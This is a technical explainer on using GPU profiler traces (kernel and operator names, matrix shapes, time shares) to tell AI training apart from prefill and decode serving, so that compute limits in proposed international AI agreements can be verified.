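# GPU kernels and framework operators that distinguish AI training from prefill and decode serving

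## What a GPU trace records, and what training, prefill and decode each do

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the computing for modern AI, and the work falls into two broad kinds. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs, and offering those outputs to users is called serving the model. For both kinds of work, the GPU runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as a matrix multiplication. A profiler records each kernel's name, start time and duration in a log called a trace. Engineers collect traces to find out why their code is slow, but an inspector could also use one to work out whether a GPU was training a model or serving one.

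Several proposed international agreements on AI depend on someone being able to tell training from inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as an addition). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, so monitors would first have to find out whether chips are running old models or training new ones. If they could not get enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off, so a weak test would also hurt people doing only permitted inference.

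Other work on AI verification also distinguishes training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists "no large training run on known chips" as one of three example goals for verification. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in checking only that monitored chips run inference from permitted models, but she cautions against relying on this alone. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives "inference and not training" as an example of a claim worth proving, though Amodo builds verification hardware and so has a stake in the matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which would send inspectors on site to verify what chips are doing.

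*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift computing power from capabilities research towards uses such as serving customers. This division differs from the one between training and inference, because research also involves plenty of inference. A trace would be a poor guide to whether a customer or a researcher had requested that inference.

Even under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a trace would provide only part of the evidence needed to check compliance. The treaty defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", so a run could count as training without producing the gradient kernels that most training produces. It also limits the total compute used. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s (an NVIDIA data-centre GPU) would need about a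 week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A one-minute trace can show what kind of work was under way in that minute, but the total has to come from another source, at present mostly the developers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the existing compute rules in the EU and the United States rely on figures that companies report themselves.

Traces also require cooperation, since the profiler is software that runs on the machine being inspected. Scher and colleagues list possible verification methods: inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of workloads, and reruns of declared workloads. A trace would fit most naturally as evidence for a declaration or for comparison with a rerun. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged rules on data-centre computation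 to be unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### From a Python call to a kernel

PyTorch, the framework in which researchers write most large models, has its own profiler, and its traces have four layers. AMD's *Performance report column reference* (2026), part of the manual for the chipmaker's trace-analysis tool TraceLens, includes the full record of a single linear layer. Linear layers hold most of a language model's weights. Each one multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and, in many models, adds a vector of biases. Without its side branches, the record has this structure:

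```
Linear (nn.Module)                 Python call
└─ aten::linear                    operator
   └─ aten::addmm                  operator that launches kernels
      └─ hipExtModuleLaunchKernel  runtime launch
         └─ Cijk_Alik_Bljk_...     kernel on the GPU
```

The top line is the code that a developer wrote. It calls `aten::linear`, an operator, which is a named operation that PyTorch can carry out. PyTorch's dispatcher, which chooses an implementation for the device and number format, passes the work to `aten::addmm`, which multiplies two matrices and adds a third term. Nothing goes to the GPU until this operator makes a launch call to the vendor's runtime library. The call puts the kernel in a queue, and the GPU runs it when its turn comes, so the trace records the launch and the kernel as separate entries with separate times.

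The full trace also contains two `aten::copy_` operators before the multiplication. Each launches a small kernel, most likely to convert the input and the weights to a lower-precision format. `aten::addmm` then launches two kernels. In a similar call that AMD breaks down, an elementwise kernel (one that treats each number separately) takes 2.3 microseconds and the matrix multiplication takes 45.2. So one line of Python can leave four kernels in the trace, with nearly all the arithmetic in one of them. TraceLens assigns GPU time only to the operators that launch kernels directly, which avoids counting the same time under both `aten::linear` and `aten::addmm`.

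The name `aten::addmm` stays the same across vendors' hardware because PyTorch defines the operation once and each vendor supplies an implementation. Kernel names vary because they belong to the implementations. The same multiplication appears under a name starting with `nvjet_` or `cutlass_` on an NVIDIA GPU and with `Cijk_` on an AMD one. A sample profile from vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models, contains another NVIDIA form, `sm90_xmma_gemm_bf16...`, which encodes the chip generation, the operation, the number format and the size of the blocks into which the kernel cuts the matrices. An inspector can't tell from the name what the multiplication was for. AMD adds that one kernel name can stand for different computations, depending on the shape, number format and memory layout of the inputs. An inspector who relied on kernel names would need a separate list for each vendor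 and would have to revise it whenever the libraries changed, while a list of operator names would stay valid longer.

If the profiler recorded shapes, the trace also gives the size of every input to an operator. In AMD's example, the inputs to `aten::addmm` are a 1,024 × 512 matrix, a 512 × 256 matrix and a vector of 256 numbers. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes about 2MKN floating-point operations (FLOP), so this call performed roughly 268 million. An inspector can use shapes to add up the FLOP in a trace and compare the total with the treaty limits, which are written in the same unit. Shapes can also indicate the role of a multiplication when its name does not.

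That second use matters because TraceLens's operator families don't always separate forward from backward work. Attention, convolution and batch normalization each have one family for the forward direction and another for the backward, but matrix multiplication has a single family, GEMM (general matrix-matrix multiplication), for both. GEMM kernels also take most of the GPU time in vLLM's sample, where the four largest entries are all GEMMs and together account for 82.7%.

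### What graph replay removes

The description so far applies to eager execution, in which PyTorch calls each operator anew on every pass. Serving engines often avoid this because generating one token takes a long series of very short kernels, and the host CPU can take longer to launch them than the GPU takes to run them. Instead, the engine records the series once as a graph, then replays it with a single call.

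Replay skips the operators, so the trace lacks their metadata. According to AMD's *Generate a PyTorch inference performance report* (2026), the trace of a replay still contains the kernel launches but not the call stacks or input shapes. A serving trace may therefore have no operator layer for most of its kernels, in which case the inspector has to rely on vendor-specific kernel names.

The profiler can also trace the capture phase, when the engine runs the operators to build the graph, and TraceLens can merge that trace into the replay trace. But vLLM writes the capture trace only once, when the server starts, and only if someone has enabled an option that is off by default. An inspector examining a running server would probably have to ask for a restart. Running the same model eagerly and comparing the two traces is a weaker substitute, because eager execution may use different kernels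 and may fuse operations (merge several into one kernel) differently.

Other profiler settings also limit what a trace contains. vLLM does not record shapes by default, and a profile restricted to GPU activity omits the host processor's annotations. Proton, another profiler that works with vLLM, does not collect replayed kernels unless the user enables graph attribution. An inspector therefore has to know how the profiler was configured before drawing conclusions from a missing kernel.

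Leaving a detailed profiler running all the time is also impractical. vLLM's developers warn that profiling slows inference significantly, and they advise sending only a few requests while it is on. Writing out the trace of about 100 requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes around ten minutes on an H100. In practice, a trace is a short sample, and whether it contains a given phase depends on how often that phase occurs.

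### One training step

A training step for a language model begins with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the tokens go through the model layer by layer, and each linear layer produces the chain of trace entries described above. The framework keeps many intermediate results for later. By the end of the pass, the model has assigned a probability to every possible next token at every position. A loss function then compares those probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and returns one number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better.

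The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse. For each weight, it computes a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A linear layer that uses one matrix multiplication in the forward pass normally uses two in the backward pass.

Large training runs split each batch across many GPUs. Each GPU processes different text and so computes different gradients, which the GPUs combine through a collective, a communication operation in which they all take part. Finally, an optimizer such as Adam uses the combined gradients to update the weights for the next step.

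These phases overlap and interleave in a trace. The GPUs can start combining gradients from the last layers while the backward pass is still working on earlier layers. In AMD's 56.7-second sample from a distributed training workload, communication was in progress 30.34% of the time, but it ran without concurrent computation only 0.42% of the time. Some training code also discards intermediate results to save memory and repeats parts of the forward pass during the backward pass, so forward kernels appear in the middle of backward work. TraceLens has an option to label these kernels. With gradient accumulation, several forward and backward passes precede each optimizer step, so a short trace can miss the optimizer.

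### One served request

Serving a request begins with prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. This forward pass is much like the one in training. Each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and the engine stores them in GPU memory as the key-value cache (KV cache). To generate later tokens, the model reads the earlier text's keys and values from this cache instead of computing them again.

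Decode produces the rest of the answer. In each pass, the model processes the newest token, and its attention layers read the cache and add one entry to it. The model then outputs the next token, which becomes the input to the following pass. An answer of 500 tokens normally takes about 500 passes. Decode computes no loss or gradients and runs no optimizer, so the weights don't change.

A busy server works on many requests at once, and one engine step can combine the prefill of a new request with the decoding of others. AMD's tool therefore splits serving traces into mixed prefill-decode steps and decode-only steps. Mixed steps are rare in one of AMD's example settings, where 32 requests run at a time and their answers vary between about 820 and 1,024 tokens, averaging roughly 920. Each request occupies its place for about 920 steps, so with 32 places a new request enters about every 29 steps.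 Only about 3.5% of steps involve prefill, and a trace of twenty consecutive steps could easily contain no prefill.

Kernels that clearly indicate serving can take up very little GPU time. In vLLM's sample, `reshape_and_cache_flash`, the kernel that writes keys and values into the cache, ran 18,880 times but accounts for only 0.7% of GPU time. An inspector who sorted the kernels by total time and read only the top few rows would see mostly matrix multiplications.

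The table below lists the kernels to expect in each phase. Many of the names come from AMD's list of operator families and vLLM's sample, while the assignment to phases follows from what each phase computes. Exact names will differ between frameworks and versions.

| Phase | Expected kernel families | Typical operator or kernel names |
|---|---|---|
| Training: forward pass | GEMM, forward attention, normalization, elementwise | `aten::addmm`, `aten::_flash_attention_forward` |
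| Training: loss | Softmax, reductions | `aten::_log_softmax`, `aten::nll_loss_forward` |
| Training: backward pass | GEMM in other shapes, backward attention, elementwise | `aten::mm`, `aten::_scaled_dot_product_flash_attention_backward` |
| Training: gradient reduction | Collectives | Kernel names containing `nccl` |
| Training: optimizer step | Elementwise updates to many tensors at once | `multi_tensor_apply` |
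| Serving: prefill | GEMM over many tokens, forward attention, cache writes | `FlashAttnFwd`, `reshape_and_cache_flash` |
| Serving: decode | GEMM over few tokens, attention that reads the cache, cache writes | Paged-attention kernels, `reshape_and_cache_flash` |

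## Kernels that training and serving share

GEMM appears in four of the seven phases in the table above, so finding one in a trace is almost no help in telling training from serving. Other kernels are better evidence, but each has a weakness. Some are rare in serving but take so little time that an inspector could miss them. Others are common in serving traces today only because many companies run the same software. Testing each kernel for specificity, necessity and coverage helps to keep these problems apart.

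### Specificity, necessity and coverage

Specificity is the degree to which a feature occurs in one workload and not in the other. A likelihood ratio expresses it as a number:

LR = P(feature | training) / P(feature | serving)

The ratio is the share of training traces that contain the feature divided by the share of serving traces that contain it. A ratio far above 1 is evidence of training, one near 0 is evidence of serving, and one of exactly 1 is evidence of neither.

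In a hypothetical example, an inspector has 100 one-minute traces from known training runs and 100 from known servers. Backward attention appears in 95 of the training traces and 1 of the serving traces, so its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. If one in ten GPUs at the site is training, the odds of training are 1 to 9 before the inspector checks a GPU's trace. Finding backward attention in that trace raises the odds to 95 to 9, a probability of about 91%. GEMMs appear in all 200 traces, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and finding one leaves the probability at 10%.

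Ratios for different features multiply in this way only if the features are independent within each workload, and many aren't. For example, backward attention and the backward half of an activation function come from the same backward pass, so an inspector who finds one learns little more from finding the other.

A feature is necessary to a workload if the workload cannot run without it, and a common feature may not be necessary. A kernel could appear in 99% of serving traces because most servers run one popular engine, yet a company could serve the same model without it. The distinction matters most when someone is trying to hide a training run. A likelihood ratio estimated from ordinary traces is reliable only if developers behave ordinarily, but a developer who wanted to evade inspection would remove whatever the run didn't need and might add some serving kernels to make it look like serving.

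What an inspector can conclude from a kernel's absence also depends on whether training needs that kernel. In the example, 5% of training traces and 99% of serving traces lack backward attention, a ratio of about 0.05, so not finding it would lower the probability of training from 10% to about 0.6%. That conclusion would not hold if the developer could train without the kernel or rename it.

Coverage is the share of GPU time, or of kernel calls, that a feature accounts for. It matters little in a complete trace of a training step, which would include even a kernel that ran once, but it matters more when a tool samples the GPU at intervals. Fifty randomly timed samples would have about a 70% chance of missing a kernel that takes 0.7% of GPU time, but only about a 5% chance of missing one that takes 5.7%.

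### Where the GPU time goes

In the kernel summary from vLLM's documentation, the kernels that take the most GPU time are the least specific to serving. Four GEMM kernels take 82.7% of GPU time, and a training run could launch them too. An activation function takes 5.0%, forward attention 4.1%, normalization 2.6%, and rotary embedding, which encodes each token's position, 1.9%. Training also computes all of these. Only the cache-writing kernel, at 0.7%, has no counterpart in ordinary pretraining, which processes whole sequences at once and doesn't build a KV cache.

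A 2026 NVIDIA tutorial includes a table of GPU time for one step of fine-tuning LLaMA 3.1 8B. Matrix multiplication (`aten::mm`) takes 42.1% of the time, forward attention 13.5% and backward attention 11.4%. NVIDIA presents the table as an example of its script's output, and the figures are hard to reconcile with a full training step. The model has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, plus an output layer, so a forward pass needs 225 multiplications and the backward pass about 450 more. The table lists only 258 calls to `aten::mm` and two to a low-precision variant. Backward attention also takes less time than forward attention, although it involves more arithmetic.

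*TraceLens* (Jassani, Weisz and colleagues, 2026), an AMD blog post, is a better source. It breaks down the 56.7-second training sample mentioned earlier. The run trained a Llama model with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which splits the weights, gradients and optimizer data across GPUs. Excluding communication kernels, GEMM took 79.47% of the kernel time, forward attention 6.97% and backward attention 5.71%.

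The call counts in this trace fit full training steps. The matrix sizes match the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has 80 layers, so the 160 backward-attention calls would make up two steps. There are twice as many forward-attention calls (320), as one would expect if the code discarded intermediate results and recomputed them. The GEMM count also fits if the code merges the query, key and value multiplications. Each layer then needs five GEMMs in the forward pass, four to recompute it (the last one can be skipped) and ten in the backward pass. Two steps over 80 layers, plus three GEMMs per step for the output layer, come to 3,046, the number in the trace.

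| Kernel family | Serving, vLLM | Training, Jassani and colleagues | Training, example output from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMM | 82.7% | 79.5% | 49.9%, including low precision |
| Forward attention | 4.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Backward attention | Not listed | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Activation, normalization, rotary embedding and similar small operations | 9.5% | About 4% | About 13% |
| Cache write | 0.7% | Not listed | Not listed |

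The GEMM shares in the two usable profiles differ by only three percentage points, far less than shares vary within each workload. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) reports that GEMMs took about 60% of forward and backward time when training Llama 3 8B on eight AMD GPUs. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GEMMs took more than 93% of kernel time when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model ran a chat workload on one GPU. With each layer split across four GPUs, communication took over 60% of decode time, which left less than 40% for GEMMs and everything else. GEMM share would be a poor way for an inspector to classify workloads, because it would mostly reflect model size and the number of GPUs.

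### How the shared kernels score

GEMM fails the specificity test and passes the other two. Both workloads need it to multiply token activations by the same weight matrices, and it usually takes the largest share of GPU time. Wang and colleagues found that the five most time-consuming kernels took over 90% of prefill time and over 85% of decode time, with GEMMs dominant in both phases. The sizes of the matrices distinguish the workloads better than the operation itself. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes training matrices as close to square and decode matrices as long and thin.

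Training and serving also share the specialised GEMMs used in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) lists a fused mixture-of-experts kernel among the few kernels that most served models share. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which profiles further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, lists grouped expert GEMMs among the kernels that take substantial time. *FlashInfer-Bench* also includes sampling kernels, which pick the next token from the model's probabilities. These are more typical of serving, because in pretraining the next token is already in the data, but reinforcement learning also needs them because the model generates text as part of its training.

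Forward attention is hardly better than GEMM at distinguishing training from serving. Both workloads must relate each token to earlier ones, and both often use FlashAttention, a family of kernels that computes attention in small blocks to avoid moving large intermediate matrices through GPU memory. The serving trace contains `FlashAttnFwdSm90`, and the training trace contains `flash_attn::_flash_attn_forward`. Neither workload strictly requires fused attention. VeOmni, a training framework, uses FlashAttention 2 by default but offers an "eager" option that computes attention through ordinary PyTorch operators. With that option, attention would appear in a trace as extra matrix multiplications and a softmax.

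Forward attention's share of GPU time depends heavily on sequence length. Kurzynski and colleagues found that GEMM time grew in proportion to batch size times sequence length, while forward-attention time grew with the square of sequence length. Doubling the length of training sequences therefore roughly doubles GEMM time and quadruples forward-attention time. A high attention share is better evidence of long inputs than of either training or serving.

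A backward attention kernel is a far more specific sign of training, because serving has no reason to compute gradients. Its share of kernel time varies with the model's design. Backward attention took 5.7% of kernel time in the Llama trace, while in *SLAI T-Rex* a single gradient kernel for DeepSeek's sparse attention took 16.86%. That kernel is named `SparseAttnSharedkvGrad`, so a search for "backward", the word PyTorch uses in its operator names, would have missed it.

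Normalization keeps the numbers inside a model at a stable scale. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies the result by learned weights:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(mean(x²) + ε) × weight

Training and serving both need RMSNorm in every forward pass, but it can look quite different in a trace. In NVIDIA's training example, PyTorch uses separate operators for squaring (`aten::pow`), averaging (`aten::mean`), the inverse square root (`aten::rsqrt`) and multiplication. vLLM uses one fused kernel, `fused_add_rms_norm`, which also adds the layer's earlier input back in. The separate operators are mainly a sign of unoptimized code rather than of training, since running a model in plain PyTorch without training it would also produce them. NVIDIA's tutorial later replaces them with a single custom kernel, after which they should disappear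 from the training trace.

Rotary embedding rotates pairs of numbers in a token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, which lets the model use the distance between tokens. The kernel has a ratio near 1 for any model that uses this method. The gradient of a rotation is the opposite rotation, so training code can use one kernel for both the forward and backward passes and change only the sign of the angle. It may therefore be impossible to tell which pass a kernel call belongs to.

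Activation functions are slightly more revealing. Llama uses SiLU, which multiplies a number x by σ(x), the sigmoid function, and then multiplies the result by the output of a parallel matrix multiplication. In Jassani and colleagues' trace, a kernel named `triton_poi_fused_mul_silu_7` does this work. Another kernel in the trace has the longer name `triton_poi_fused_add_fill_mul_sigmoid_silu_sub_7`. The compiler builds such names from the operations it has merged, and the extra addition and subtraction fit the derivative of SiLU:

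σ(x) × (1 + x × (1 − σ(x)))

The kernel with the longer name ran 160 times, as many times as backward attention, and took 0.80% of kernel time. An inspector who knew the formula could treat this kernel as good evidence of a backward pass, but only for models that use this activation function and code that compiles it this way.

### One operation, several implementations

Two workloads can run the same operation with different kernels. In a trace, SiLU may appear as vLLM's `act_and_mul_kernel`, a generated `triton_` kernel, or a kernel from Liger, a library that VeOmni uses by default for activation functions and rotary embeddings in training. The kernel's name identifies the software that supplied it. AMD's guide attributes the `Cijk_` prefix to Tensile, `cutlass_` to CUTLASS, and `at::native` to PyTorch's own kernels.

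The prefix `vllm::` works like these library names. Four kernels in vLLM's sample have it (activation, normalization, rotary embedding and cache write), and together they take 10.2% of GPU time. Since vLLM is a serving engine, finding the prefix should make an inspector think it more likely that the GPU is serving a model. But three of the four kernels, which account for 9.5 of those 10.2 percentage points, perform operations that training also needs. Only the cache write performs an operation that is itself evidence of serving.

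Training code can also use vLLM's kernels directly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a reinforcement learning run in which the trainer, TorchTitan, used vLLM's forward operations for SiLU and RMSNorm. The developers added backward passes, which vLLM lacked because serving doesn't use them. They shared the operations so that the trainer and the serving engine would compute the same probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a serving engine generates text and the trainer recomputes the probability of each token. Computers round the result of every addition, so two kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different probabilities, and these small errors can make training unstable. The developers checked every kernel in the forward pass until the two systems' results matched to the last bit. A trace of that trainer would probably contain `vllm::`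 kernels alongside a backward pass.

That early version ran 2.4 times slower than one without matched kernels. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports a smaller slowdown. It presents a shared specification that fixes which implementation the trainer and the serving engine use for each part of the model. In its sample configuration, a single kernel covers the trainer's forward pass, prefill and decode for one group of operations. On eight H100s, an average reinforcement learning step took 1,534 seconds, about 25% longer than the unmatched system's 1,225. Over 50 steps, Jiang saw no meaningful gain in the model's reward, so developers whose runs are already stable have little reason to accept the slowdown. Jiang does cite a run at another company, Fireworks, in which the mismatch coincided with a collapse in reward around step 20, while a matched run stayed stable.

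If this practice spreads, forward kernel names will be much less useful for telling training from serving, since the same names will appear in both. Backward kernels will still indicate training, because training needs gradients even when its forward pass matches the server's.

The `vllm::` prefix can also be missing from a real server, even one that runs vLLM. According to vLLM's *CustomOp*, the engine turns off many of its custom operations by default when it uses PyTorch's Inductor compiler, which generates fused kernels in Triton, a language for writing GPU code. Compiled training code gets kernels from the same compiler, as the SiLU names above show. In reinforcement learning, the overlap can go further. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a trainer and a vLLM generator that share compilation, which cut startup time by 36 seconds.

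Fusing a neutral kernel with another operation can tie it to one workload. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists an option, available only on AMD hardware, that merges rotary embedding with the write to the KV cache. Rotary embedding alone points to neither workload, but the merged kernel points to serving, so an inspector who matched only the word "rotary" would misclassify it as neutral.

### How TraceLens sorts operators

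TraceLens categorizes some operators by name and others by the kernels they launch. AMD designed the categories for finding slow code, so the last column below is a judgement based on what each category computes.

| TraceLens category | What puts an operator in it | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| `GEMM` | Operator name, such as `aten::mm` or `aten::addmm` | Neither |
| `SDPA_fwd` (forward attention) | Operator name | Neither |
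| `elementwise`, `reduce` | PyTorch's native kernels of these types | Neither |
| `triton` | Operator name beginning with `triton` | Neither |
| `SDPA_bwd`, `CONV_bwd`, `BN_bwd` (backward attention, convolution and batch normalization) | Operator name | Training, strongly |
| `multi_tensor_apply` | Kernel name | Training, weakly |
| `other` | No match with the rules above | Neither |

AMD's *Profiling options in Magpie’s benchmark mode* adds an `InferenceAttention` category for serving traces. The category is associated more with serving than with training, but the document still lists it beside plain `GEMM`.

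In Jassani and colleagues' training trace, categories that are about as typical of serving as of training account for about 92% of the kernel time. `SDPA_bwd` and `multi_tensor_apply` account for the other 8%. `multi_tensor_apply` is a PyTorch routine that applies one operation to many tensors (arrays of numbers) in a single launch. It is more typical of training because optimizers use it to update many weights together. But 640 of the 644 calls in this category came from `aten::_foreach_copy_`, which only copies data, so the category is weaker evidence of training than its share of kernel time suggests. The four remaining calls took about 74 milliseconds, or 0.13% of kernel time, and the category alone doesn't show whether they updated any weights.

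The `other` category contains better evidence. One of its operators, `aten::_chunk_cat`, ran 162 times, and the trace also contains 162 reduce-scatters, the collective that FSDP uses to sum gradients and give each GPU part of the result. The matching counts suggest that `aten::_chunk_cat` was packing gradients for the GPUs to exchange. An inspector who read only the category totals could easily miss this, because `other` was only 1.46%. The `GEMM` total obscures even more, because it combines forward and backward multiplications, which can be told apart only by their input shapes.

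## Backward operators and the weight-gradient multiplication

An inspector needs to know how a framework computes gradients to tell forward multiplications from backward ones. In PyTorch, a component called autograd computes them, and its operations appear as named events in the trace. Looking for these names is the quickest way to spot a backward pass, but compilers, custom code and some profiler settings can remove them. The multiplication that computes a weight's gradient is harder to remove, and its shape usually identifies it even when its kernel has a generic name.

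### How autograd runs a backward pass

During the forward pass, autograd records each operation as a node in a graph, according to PyTorch's *autograd.rst*. Each node can compute the derivative of its operation and stores any intermediate results needed to do so. Autograd then follows the graph from the loss back to the weights, applying the chain rule at each node. It builds a new graph for every forward pass.

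Red Hat (2026) gives a small example, y = x² + 3x + 1 at x = 2. In the backward pass, the square contributes a gradient of 2x = 4 and the multiplication by 3 contributes 3. Autograd adds them and returns 7. In a trace, the nodes would be named `PowBackward0`, `MulBackward0` and `AddBackward0`.

PyTorch records a graph by default in any forward pass whose weights could need gradients, even if the developer only wants the output, so a recorded graph isn't evidence of training. Inference code normally turns recording off, but the GPU can run the same forward kernels either way. The first evidence of training appears when someone asks for gradients and autograd's engine starts working through the graph.

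### The names a backward pass leaves

PyTorch's *Program Listing for File function.h*, part of the framework's source code, shows that the profiler records each node under its own name. It also records a sequence number that ties the node to its forward operator. For a linear layer with a bias, the backward entries look like this:

```
autograd::engine::evaluate_function: AddmmBackward0   engine event
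└─ AddmmBackward0                                     autograd node
   └─ aten::mm                                        operator that launches a kernel
      └─ GEMM kernel                                  generic name
```

PyTorch's developers added the top line in *Add a record scope around autograd::engine::evaluate_function* because some backward operations, such as custom C++ functions, otherwise didn't show up in traces. Another useful name is `AccumulateGrad`, a node that ends a path through the graph and adds the new gradient to the one stored with a weight.

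The forum thread *Speeding up backward pass* includes a profile of five training steps run with PyTorch's compiler. `CompiledFunctionBackward`, which replaces the separate nodes of the compiled code, covers 368 of the 547 milliseconds of GPU time. Backward attention takes 31.6% of GPU time and forward attention 12.6%, with 75 calls each. The compiler also put "backward" in the names of some kernels it generated, such as `triton_per_fused_native_layer_norm_backward_83`.

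The developer had labeled the relevant code `backward_pass`, but the profile assigns only 6 microseconds of GPU time to that label. The kernels probably fell outside it because the engine runs GPU work on a separate thread for each device, as PyTorch (2022) describes. An inspector who trusted the label would conclude that the run did almost no backward work. In the same profile, `AccumulateGrad` ran 583 times per step with no recorded GPU time. A profile restricted to GPU activity would omit it, along with the engine events.

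The table lists backward names for the main operations in a language model. Only some of them are kernel names, which can still be present when the operator layer is missing.

| Operation | Operators | Examples of kernel names |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | `aten::_flash_attention_backward`, `aten::_scaled_dot_product_flash_attention_backward`, `aten::_efficient_attention_backward` | `_attn_bwd_preprocess` |
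| Normalization | `aten::native_layer_norm_backward` | `_rmsnorm_bwd_kernel`, `triton_..._native_layer_norm_backward_...` |
| Cross-entropy loss | `aten::nll_loss_backward`, `aten::_log_softmax_backward_data` | Varies with the library |
| Linear layer | `aten::mm` | Generic GEMM names |

The attention operators' inputs, as well as their names, are specific to gradients. According to PyTorch's *Template Function at::symint::_scaled_dot_product_flash_attention_backward*, the function takes the gradient of the attention output as its first input and returns three tensors: the gradients for the queries, keys and values. A server has no output gradient to pass to it. The kernel name in the attention row comes from Triton's *Fused Attention* tutorial, which abbreviates "backward" to "bwd", as NVIDIA does in its fine-tuning tutorial. A text search should cover "backward", "bwd" and "grad".

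In the backward calculation for the loss, the gradient for each possible next token is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it was the token that actually came next. NVIDIA's tutorial has a dedicated kernel for this, and the kernel processes the vocabulary in chunks to save memory.

### How the names disappear

Training doesn't require autograd. *train_gpt2.cu*, which trains the small language model GPT-2, calls hand-written functions such as `layernorm_backward` and `gelu_backward_inplace` directly, so a trace of it would contain no autograd events. Another of its functions, `fused_classifier`, computes the loss and the first gradient together, although its name doesn't mention gradients. The boundary between the forward and backward passes therefore falls inside a single operation.

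Some backward node names are missing from low-precision training for a different reason. PyTorch generates nodes such as `AddmmBackward0` from a file of derivative formulas. In *The backward for _scaled_mm*, a forum user found no entry in that file for `aten::_scaled_mm`, the operator for 8-bit multiplication. Libraries that train in 8-bit formats therefore have to supply their own backward code, under names their developers choose.

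Fusion can remove most of what remains. A GEMM kernel computes its output in tiles, small blocks that it holds on the chip before writing them to memory. *CODA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies nearby operations to each tile before the kernel writes it out. In the backward pass, for example, the kernel that computes a gradient can also multiply it by the derivative of the activation function. CODA also moves normalization and the loss into GEMM kernels, except for some small reductions. It is a single-GPU prototype. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote most of one version of its kernels under light human supervision. Custom kernels are becoming easy to write, so any fixed list of backward names will go out of date faster.

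CODA leaves attention as a separate operation, so backward attention would probably still be visible. It also leaves the weight gradients as GEMMs.

### The three multiplications of a linear layer

A linear layer without a bias computes

Y = XW

X holds the layer's input, with one row per token and one column per input feature. If there are M tokens, K input features and N output features, X is M × K, the weight matrix W is K × N, and Y is M × N. Each entry of Y is a sum over input features. For token t and output feature j,

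Y[t, j] = Σₖ X[t, k] · W[k, j]

In the backward pass, the layer receives dY, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output Y, from the layer above. From dY it computes dX, which the layer below needs, and dW, which an optimizer such as Adam uses to update the weights.

Changing one input, X[t, k], affects all the output features of the same token. The chain rule adds up these effects:

dX[t, k] = Σⱼ dY[t, j] · W[k, j], or in matrix form dX = dY·Wᵀ

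Changing one weight, W[k, j], affects output feature j of every token, because all tokens go through the same weights. The sum therefore runs over tokens:

dW[k, j] = Σₜ X[t, k] · dY[t, j], or in matrix form dW = Xᵀ·dY

Suppose a weight multiplies an input of 2 for one token and 3 for another, and the gradients at the output are 0.1 and −0.2. The gradient for the weight is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × (−0.2) = −0.4. This sums the two tokens' contributions into one number, and the same happens for every other weight. The output of the weight-gradient GEMM is therefore a K × N matrix, the same shape as W, with no token dimension.

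NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* gives the same result in its table of GEMM dimensions. The batch size, here the number of tokens, is one dimension of the output in the forward and dX multiplications, but the GEMM sums over it in the dW multiplication.

### A worked example

NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* uses a model with about 5 billion parameters as its example. Each step processes 31 sequences of 512 tokens, or 15,872 tokens in total. One of the four linear layers in each block produces the queries, keys and values for attention, using a 4,096 × 12,288 weight matrix.

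| Multiplication | Inputs | Output | Sums over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, Y = XW | 15,872 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 12,288 | 15,872 × 12,288 | 4,096 input features |
| dX = dY·Wᵀ | 15,872 × 12,288 and 12,288 × 4,096 | 15,872 × 4,096 | 12,288 output features |
| dW = Xᵀ·dY | 4,096 × 15,872 and 15,872 × 12,288 | 4,096 × 12,288 | 15,872 tokens |

Each of the three multiplications takes 2 × 15,872 × 4,096 × 12,288 operations, about 1.6 trillion. On a B300, a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the forward multiplication takes 1.071 milliseconds in the 16-bit format BF16. Across all four linear layers in a block, the forward multiplications take 4.196 milliseconds in total, the dX multiplications 4.290 and the dW multiplications 4.272. These totals are within about 2% of one another, so an inspector couldn't tell the three types apart by duration.

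Shape doesn't reliably identify dX either. Each block also contains a layer that expands every token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 16,384 and another that shrinks it back. The dX multiplication for the expanding layer has the same shape as the shrinking layer's forward multiplication, and vice versa. In NVIDIA's model, three of the four dX shapes also occur in the forward pass, but none of the four dW shapes do.

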